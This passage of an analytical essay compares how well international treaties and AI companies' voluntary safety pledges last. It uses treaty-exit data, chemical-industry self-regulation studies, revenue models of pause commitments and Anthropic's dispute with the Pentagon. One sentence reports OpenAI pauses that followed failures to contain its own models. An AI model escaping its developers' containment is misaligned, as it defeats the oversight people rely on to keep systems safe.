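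Helfer considers exits infrequent but far more routine than lawyers had assumed, with one every ten days on average since 1975. Many had little to do with states breaking their word. Foreign ministries sometimes withdraw from treaties that no longer serve any purpose. Under some labour and shipping conventions, a state that ratifies the revised version automatically leaves the old one, much as a company replaces its framework with a better version. However, Helfer's count excludes treaties between two states, such as the ABM and INF treaties, and treaties without an exit clause.

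Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses a stricter definition and gives a much lower figure. It counts only unilateral exits, in which one state leaves a multilateral treaty and the others remain bound. There were 572 such exits between 1945 and 2010 and 74,255 ratifications, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. The two datasets cover different sets of treaties, so the definition does not explain the whole difference. Still, both suggest that the famous arms treaties make binding commitments look more fragile than they usually are.

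Schmidt also compared how often other countries ratified agreements with a state before and after it left a treaty. In the seven years after the exit, the state's fellow members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it. Countries outside the treaty showed no similar reaction, although the exit was just as public to them. If the result holds, a treaty lasts partly because leaving it damages relations with the states that relied on it. A company that rewrites its own policy may disappoint staff, customers and officials, but none of them signed an agreement that the company has left.

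Treaties with exit clauses are not necessarily weak. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty series, which avoids a bias toward famous cases, and found withdrawal clauses in most of them. She argues that states design these clauses to suit the problem each treaty addresses. Helfer also found that the clauses vary. Some treaties let a party leave at any time, others only after a fixed number of years or at set intervals. The most common clause requires advance notice but no reason, though arms control treaties often require an explanation, which is unusual.

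*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one member's departure seldom destroys an institution, but that several departures can. The banks' alliance ended after several members left, while the Ottawa Convention has so far survived five departures.

### A pledge that lasted and changed little

No comparable sample of AI pledges exists. The best large-scale evidence on company promises comes from Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989 in response to the gas disaster at Bhopal, India. The association required its members to join the programme and to follow its codes of conduct, one of which called for continuing cuts in pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year. Until 2002 the programme required no outside certification, and it had no penalties for poor performance.

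In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the first large test of Responsible Care. They used the emissions that about 1,500 chemical firms reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in one of the two main models they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period, so a member could report large reductions that membership had not caused.

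Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out weaknesses in both of King and Lenox's models. One didn't correct for the kind of firm that chose to join. The other did, but it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method uses the fact that a firm joins with all its plants at once. If local regulators force a chemical company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, including its plant in Louisiana, which has no other new reason to pollute less. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then falls, the programme is probably the cause. This assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread from one plant to the other, which the study tests statistically.

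Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution intensity from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9% higher relative to plant size than that of comparable non-members. The exact figure is uncertain because the study had to use the number of employees as a stand-in for output, but many variations of the analysis found no benefit.

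Responsible Care looks durable if judged by its text and membership. King and Lenox counted 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. But its members' conduct was poor, at least on pollution. This suggests that the unchanged texts of the White House and Seoul commitments are little reassurance that companies are keeping them.

### Whether legal form is the cause

Even if treaties last longer, a selection effect may explain the difference, rather than the treaties' legal force. A fair test would compare similar states, some legally bound and some not, that face the same temptation to break their commitments.

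The International Monetary Fund allows a rough comparison between countries that have accepted a binding obligation and countries that have not. Under Article VIII of its founding agreement, a member promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. Members could put off accepting this duty for as long as they liked, so some were bound by it while others were not. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she took account of their economic circumstances. She argued that governments wanted to protect their reputation with investors and kept the rule more reliably when neighbouring countries did.

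Jana von Stein re-examined the same case in 2005. Governments often removed their restrictions before they accepted Article VIII, and the IMF encouraged them to do so. The countries that signed therefore differed from the rest in ways that economic statistics may miss, such as a government's determination to keep its markets open. Von Stein built a model that allowed for such differences and found that the legal commitment then had little effect of its own. On her account, the treaty mostly screened for countries that were already likely to comply.

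Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that year. They matched countries that had accepted the duty with similar ones that had not, and still found that the commitment made a difference. Matching can adjust only for differences that researchers observe, and von Stein's correction for unobserved differences depends on assumptions about them. Legal form may have some effect, but a simple comparison of members with non-members will probably exaggerate it.

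Selection can also make a voluntary programme look worse in a crude comparison than it really is. King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's good name. Both kinds of selection may affect AI pledges, since some companies may have signed promises that already fitted their practices and others may have signed to improve their reputations.

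George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a different objection in 1996. They argued that states comply with most treaties, even without penalties, because those treaties require little change in behavior. High compliance rates therefore do not show that international law works well without much enforcement, as many scholars had thought. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The deeper the treaty, the more reason states have to cheat and the stronger the enforcement it needs. The Kyoto Protocol's perfect compliance record fits this argument well, because the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc had produced much of the required fall in emissions before the targets applied.

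The same reasoning makes the AI frameworks harder to judge. A company that promises to pause at a dangerous capability has made a deep commitment only if it expects to build a model with that capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies outside the five leading developers had the top score on 16 of its 65 criteria. G42, for example, scored 90% for its management risk committee and for its commitment to annual external audits. The study suggests that the leaders could learn from these practices, or that companies further from the frontier can publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. If the second explanation is right, some of the most durable AI pledges will be those that never required a company to change what it did. Anthropic's high rate of weakening may partly reflect how much it had originally promised.

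The frameworks and the treaties also differ in subject matter, which makes the effect of legal form hard to isolate. All the frameworks deal with a technology that changes within months, while most of the treaties deal with missiles, mines or chemicals, which change over decades. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* has a similar problem with its six ways of governing AI. The voluntary commitments cover the most capable systems and also have the weakest design, so either could explain their failings, and the paper treats its patterns as hypotheses. To separate the effect of legal form from that of subject matter, researchers would need a binding agreement on frontier AI that had been in force for several years.

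### Survival and effect

A treaty can also survive without achieving much. The largest review of the evidence is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which Steven Hoffman and his colleagues published in 2022. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies measuring the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

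Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. In other fields, including the environment and human rights, an enforcement mechanism was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more through social pressure and shared norms than through slow legal processes. A well-publicised political commitment might create some of the same pressure and norms, which weakens the case that legal form itself matters.

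An average can hide successes, and the Montreal Protocol is probably one of them. Researchers can also review only treaties that someone has studied quantitatively, and it is hard to measure a war or an arms race that didn't happen. Still, the review rules out using a treaty's age to measure its value. Several of the arms treaties lasted decades, but that alone doesn't establish how many missiles their parties would otherwise have built.

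A short-lived commitment may have done more than a long-lasting one. Inspectors found Iran within the limits for as long as the United States stayed in the 2015 deal, and Karnofsky credits Anthropic's original policy with defences that have outlasted its pause commitment. Counting how often commitments are weakened does not measure these results.

### Revisable pledges and a second party's consent

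Companies can reasonably argue that their pledges should be easy to change, because they wrote the early frameworks before anyone knew which dangerous abilities would appear first or how to test for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes two purposes for a framework. The first is to help a company learn how to manage risk. Frequent revision is healthy for this purpose, and a rigid rule may distort the company's judgement of its own models. The second is to let outsiders hold the company to account, and a framework is much less useful for this if the company can rewrite it. The study concludes that current frameworks suit the first purpose better.

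Helfer describes the same trade-off for treaties. Easy exit encourages more states to join and may lead them to promise more, because they can leave if the agreement turns out badly. But it also tempts them to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners invest less in an arrangement that may not last. If negotiators make exit too hard, states may refuse to join, or may break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome. This suggests that if AI companies had needed outside permission to change their frameworks, fewer would have published one, and those that did would have promised less.

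A commitment can be flexible without letting the party that made it decide alone when to change it. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, a state that wants a looser limit has to persuade the others. Their consent gives outsiders some reason to believe that a change reflects new evidence and not just the convenience of the state requesting it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could play a similar role if it could veto any weakening of the company's rules, rather than only be consulted. Anthropic could still tighten its rules at any time. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a weakening, and mixed revisions such as version 3.4 would be hard to classify.

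The second party needs authority, because checking paperwork may not be enough. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on members' emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. King and Lenox contrasted the programme with the American nuclear industry's safety body, which had a reputation for success and was backed by a government regulator that could punish companies.

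A second party with a veto may be slow or poorly informed, or may block a correction that would make people safer. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years, whereas parties to the Montreal Protocol have to review their limits only once every four years. An outside body that had to approve every change would need technical staff who could keep up.

Requiring advance notice is a milder option, and it sometimes prevents an exit instead of only delaying it. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which limited what airlines owed to accident victims. Before the exit took effect, it obtained changes to the liability rules and withdrew the notice. If a company announced three months ahead that it would weaken a commitment, staff, customers and regulators would have a similar chance to object while the old commitment still applied.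 The delay need not be a great burden, since drafts close to version 3.0 circulated inside Anthropic for at least three months.

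## Commercial and political pressures on pledges and treaties

A notice period or a second party's veto can slow the weakening of a promise, but neither makes the promise less of a burden to keep. In a simple model, a company keeps a pledge as long as it loses less by keeping it than by breaking it. Under that assumption, a company's growth can lead it to break a pledge within a year, even if nobody there has changed their mind about safety.

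### A delay that grows dearer

Suppose a company has promised to delay a new model by three months if its safeguards aren't ready, and they aren't. Assume the delay would lose it 20% of the revenue it expected that quarter, and breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion in resignations, cancelled contracts and lost trust. The company keeps the promise while its expected quarterly revenue is below $5 billion, because the delay would then lose it less than $1 billion.

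The 20% and $1 billion figures are invented, but the revenue can be real. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

| Period | Average revenue per quarter | Cost of a three-month delay | Cost of breaking the pledge | Cheaper choice |
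|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $0.6 billion | $0.12 billion | $1 billion | Keep it |
| First half of 2026 | $8.15 billion | $1.63 billion | $1 billion | Break it |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $3.36 billion | $1 billion | Break it |

The weakest assumption is that breaking the pledge costs a company the same amount whatever its size. A bigger company has more customers and staff to lose, so breaking the pledge may cost it more. If the cost were more than 5% of annual revenue (20% of quarterly revenue), the company would keep the pledge at any size. Growth therefore weakens a pledge only if the cost of breaking it grows more slowly than revenue.

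### When a rival keeps going

If a rival does not pause, some customers switch to it during the delay and don't come back, which costs the company, say, another 30% of a quarter's revenue. Pausing then costs the company 50% of quarterly revenue, compared with 20% if the rival pauses too.

For a company with quarterly revenue of $3 billion, pausing jointly with a rival costs $0.6 billion and pausing alone costs $1.5 billion. A company that promised to pause regardless of its rival would break its promise if the rival continued, while one that promised to pause only if its rival did too could keep its promise either way.

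| Quarterly revenue | Unconditional pledge | Pledge conditional on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Below $2 billion | Holds even if the rival continues | Holds, but lets the company continue when it could have afforded to pause |
| $2 billion to $5 billion | Breaks if the rival continues | Holds |
| Above $5 billion | Breaks | Breaks if the rival pauses |

The conditional pledge is more stable only in the middle range, and it can last there without ever causing a pause. If two companies each promise to pause when the other does, both can carry on indefinitely without breaking their promises.

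The table also omits the customers a company might win by continuing to work while its rival pauses. If those customers were worth 30% of its quarterly revenue, pausing would again cost it 50%, and the conditional pledge would break at $2 billion, just like the unconditional one. If the rival noticed after a month and resumed work, the gain would shrink to about 10%, and the conditional pledge would hold up to about $3.3 billion. Companies that want to rely on conditional pledges therefore need a way to check on one another, but OpenAI has said that it often doesn't know what standards other laboratories follow.

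### What companies say about competition

Companies regularly cite competition as a reason to loosen their commitments or make them conditional. For example, Karnofsky fears that rivals would treat a lone pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Anthropic took a similar position with investors in its S-1, the registration statement for its public offering, filed on 26 October 2026. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Its central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

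A company has an interest in saying that it can't afford to stop, so these statements are weak evidence of what a pause would cost. Anthropic's voluntary delay of at least six weeks in November 2026 is better evidence. Under the assumptions above, and at the company's third-quarter revenue, the delay would have cost about $1.7 billion or more, even without a rival. Either a delay costs much less than the example assumes, perhaps because customers were happy with the existing model, or the company was weighing something the example leaves out, such as the risk of a serious incident.

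Competition can also weaken safeguards unrelated to a pause. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their guardrails as they compete with openly available Chinese models that answer almost anything.

### What Anthropic told investors

In Anthropic's S-1 filing, 93 of the 335 pages are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warns that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports.

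Anthropic disclosed less about what safety costs. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, it called safety work "resource-intensive", and said that the returns were unclear and that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. It gave no figure for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It had said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July.

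Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects the event. But the warnings may help a safety commitment survive. In the September draft, Anthropic also told investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term (The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). Someone who buys shares after reading that can hardly claim to be surprised by a delay. The risk of lawsuits also discourages firm promises, because investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus. Anthropic says its purpose is to benefit humanity, for example, but adds that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve this.

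Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a wider public good. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests. Anthropic's board could likewise approve an expensive pause and defend it in court.

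The structure lets the directors keep a costly pledge, but they have no duty to do so or to pause. Experts told La Nación that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, and Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a minimum holding sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who relied on a safety promise can't sue on that basis.

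Ordinary shareholders will have little power to vote a pledge down. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The Trust chooses three of the seven directors outright, but its majority depends on a fourth, whom it nominates with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

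This arrangement protects a pledge from investors, but the founders can still drop it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight months before it published its S-1, when it had no public shareholders to satisfy.

Investors can still exert pressure through the share price and the company's need for money. Anthropic has agreed to buy about $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, most of it under contracts it can't cancel, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Its contracts with SpaceX's AI business alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

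Anthropic owes this money whether or not it delays an AI model, so the bills don't add to the cost of a delay in the calculation above. They do leave the company less room to cut spending while it waits. It could probably cope for now, because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and three months of payments to SpaceX would use about $9 billion of that.

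### The dispute with the Department of Defense

In early 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the government's use of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always used Claude under a policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with those limits in force, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".

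Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on weapons that operate without human involvement and on surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control such weapons, and that existing law was not written to address a kind of surveillance that AI made possible.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential to it. He refused to drop the limits but offered to help the department move to another supplier.

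On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The Department of War cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

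In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said on 5 March that the vast majority of Anthropic's customers were unaffected. He was describing the formal designation, which applied only to work on the department's contracts. The estimate of billions also covered Hegseth's much broader ban. A judge blocked the measures on 26 March, so Anthropic never bore the full cost.

In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the rulings concern different laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, while the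 law in the Washington case covers the risk from "any person". The Washington majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

The department can therefore exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but the wider ban remains blocked. Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

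Anthropic kept its two limits even though a rival was ready to take the business. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break between Anthropic and the department. This suggests that a company can sometimes keep an unconditional promise even when its competitors won't make the same one.

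Yet on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic put into effect a new policy that dropped its pause commitment because of what competitors might do. The stakes may explain part of the difference. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, well under 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while a long pause would have affected the whole business. But when Anthropic refused the ultimatum, it also knew about the threatened blacklisting, which could have cost it far more than the agreement was worth. Perhaps it expected to win in court, or thought its staff's reaction to giving in would hurt it more.

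The limits were also easier to keep than a promise about Anthropic's own training, because they mostly restricted a customer. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the department used Claude. It took a considerable risk by keeping the limits in its contract terms, but nobody outside the department can confirm that they changed what the military did.

Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment, so the next company that considers refusing a government demand may expect more severe consequences.

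### What holds pledges up

Employees are probably the strongest internal support for a pledge. An open letter, such as the one that employees of AI companies published in July 2026, puts little pressure on a company unless it believes the signers might leave. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 and its revenue over the previous year as $35 billion, or about $6.6 million per employee. At that average, losing fifty people would put some $330 million a year at risk. The average is a crude guide, because the company could replace some employees easily and others hardly at all. Still, it suggests that the cost of breaking a promise rises as a company grows, contrary to the assumption in the worked example.

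Employees may also side with a competitor facing government pressure. In the Anthropic case, 38 people from major AI companies warned the court that the government's measures could discourage debate among the people who best understand the technology's risks.

Staff pressure won't always favour caution. Employees of a company about to list its shares have a lot of money at stake in its growth. Anthropic's employees can help overrule the Trust, and they could use that power to remove a safeguard as well as to defend one.

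Incidents press companies to be more careful for a while. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 both followed failures to contain its own models. But Anthropic's warning about incidents at other companies suggests a weakness in this pressure. If one company's accident damages the whole industry, each company pays for its own safeguards while its competitors share the benefit, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole.

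Customers give AI companies reasons both to keep and to abandon voluntary commitments. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). That gives a company a commercial reason to make its products reliable, but a weaker reason to withhold a product that customers already like. During Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, customers worried about being associated with a company that had kept its limits. Anthropic is more exposed to such pressure because two customers provide about a fifth of its revenue.

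The prospect of a law can encourage a company to keep its pledges for two reasons. The company may want legislators to see less need to act, or it may be preparing early for rules it expects anyway, as several companies did when they published fuller frameworks before legal deadlines. Both reasons weaken if the law looks unlikely to pass. Once enacted, a law also binds the company's rivals. In the worked example, this cuts the cost of a three-month delay from 50% of quarterly revenue to 20%, even without a penalty for breaking the law.

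### Which pressures would reach an AI treaty

Governments have usually left treaties because a rival violated the agreement (the American exit from the INF Treaty), because their security situation changed (the departures from the landmine ban) or because a new leader disliked the agreement (the American withdrawals from Paris). All three pressures would also apply to a treaty that limited the training of AI models.

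A rival's violation might do more damage to an AI treaty than it did in arms control, because violations would be harder to see. American satellites found the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, and air samples revealed the illegal CFC-11. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Without inspections or chip monitoring, a government could suspect cheating and leave the treaty even if no one had cheated. For states, as for companies with conditional pledges, the agreement would depend on how quickly each side could detect a breach.

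A changed security situation would matter because armed forces already use these models. In April 2026 the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the case continued, partly because the Pentagon was securing AI technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. A government that won't accept two limits from its own supplier might not accept limits from a treaty for long. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's limits applied only to the United States, while a treaty would also restrict US rivals.

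A new government would be a particular risk in the United States, where a president can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. But the same government may also turn against its own agreement. The Trump administration made its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 and demanded an end to the limits within months.

Commercial pressure would also affect an AI treaty, through governments that don't want to harm a valuable industry. AI companies accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gains in the main American share index in 2026, according to The New Republic. A government that agreed to restrict training would risk reducing many voters' savings, and that risk would grow with the industry. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products banned under the Montreal Protocol, but AI companies might have no comparable substitute for a more capable model.

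The law that applied the treaty to companies could offset some of this by setting fines as a share of revenue, so that breaking the rule became more expensive as a company grew. But those fines wouldn't stop the government from giving notice and leaving the treaty if the industry's losses became a political problem.
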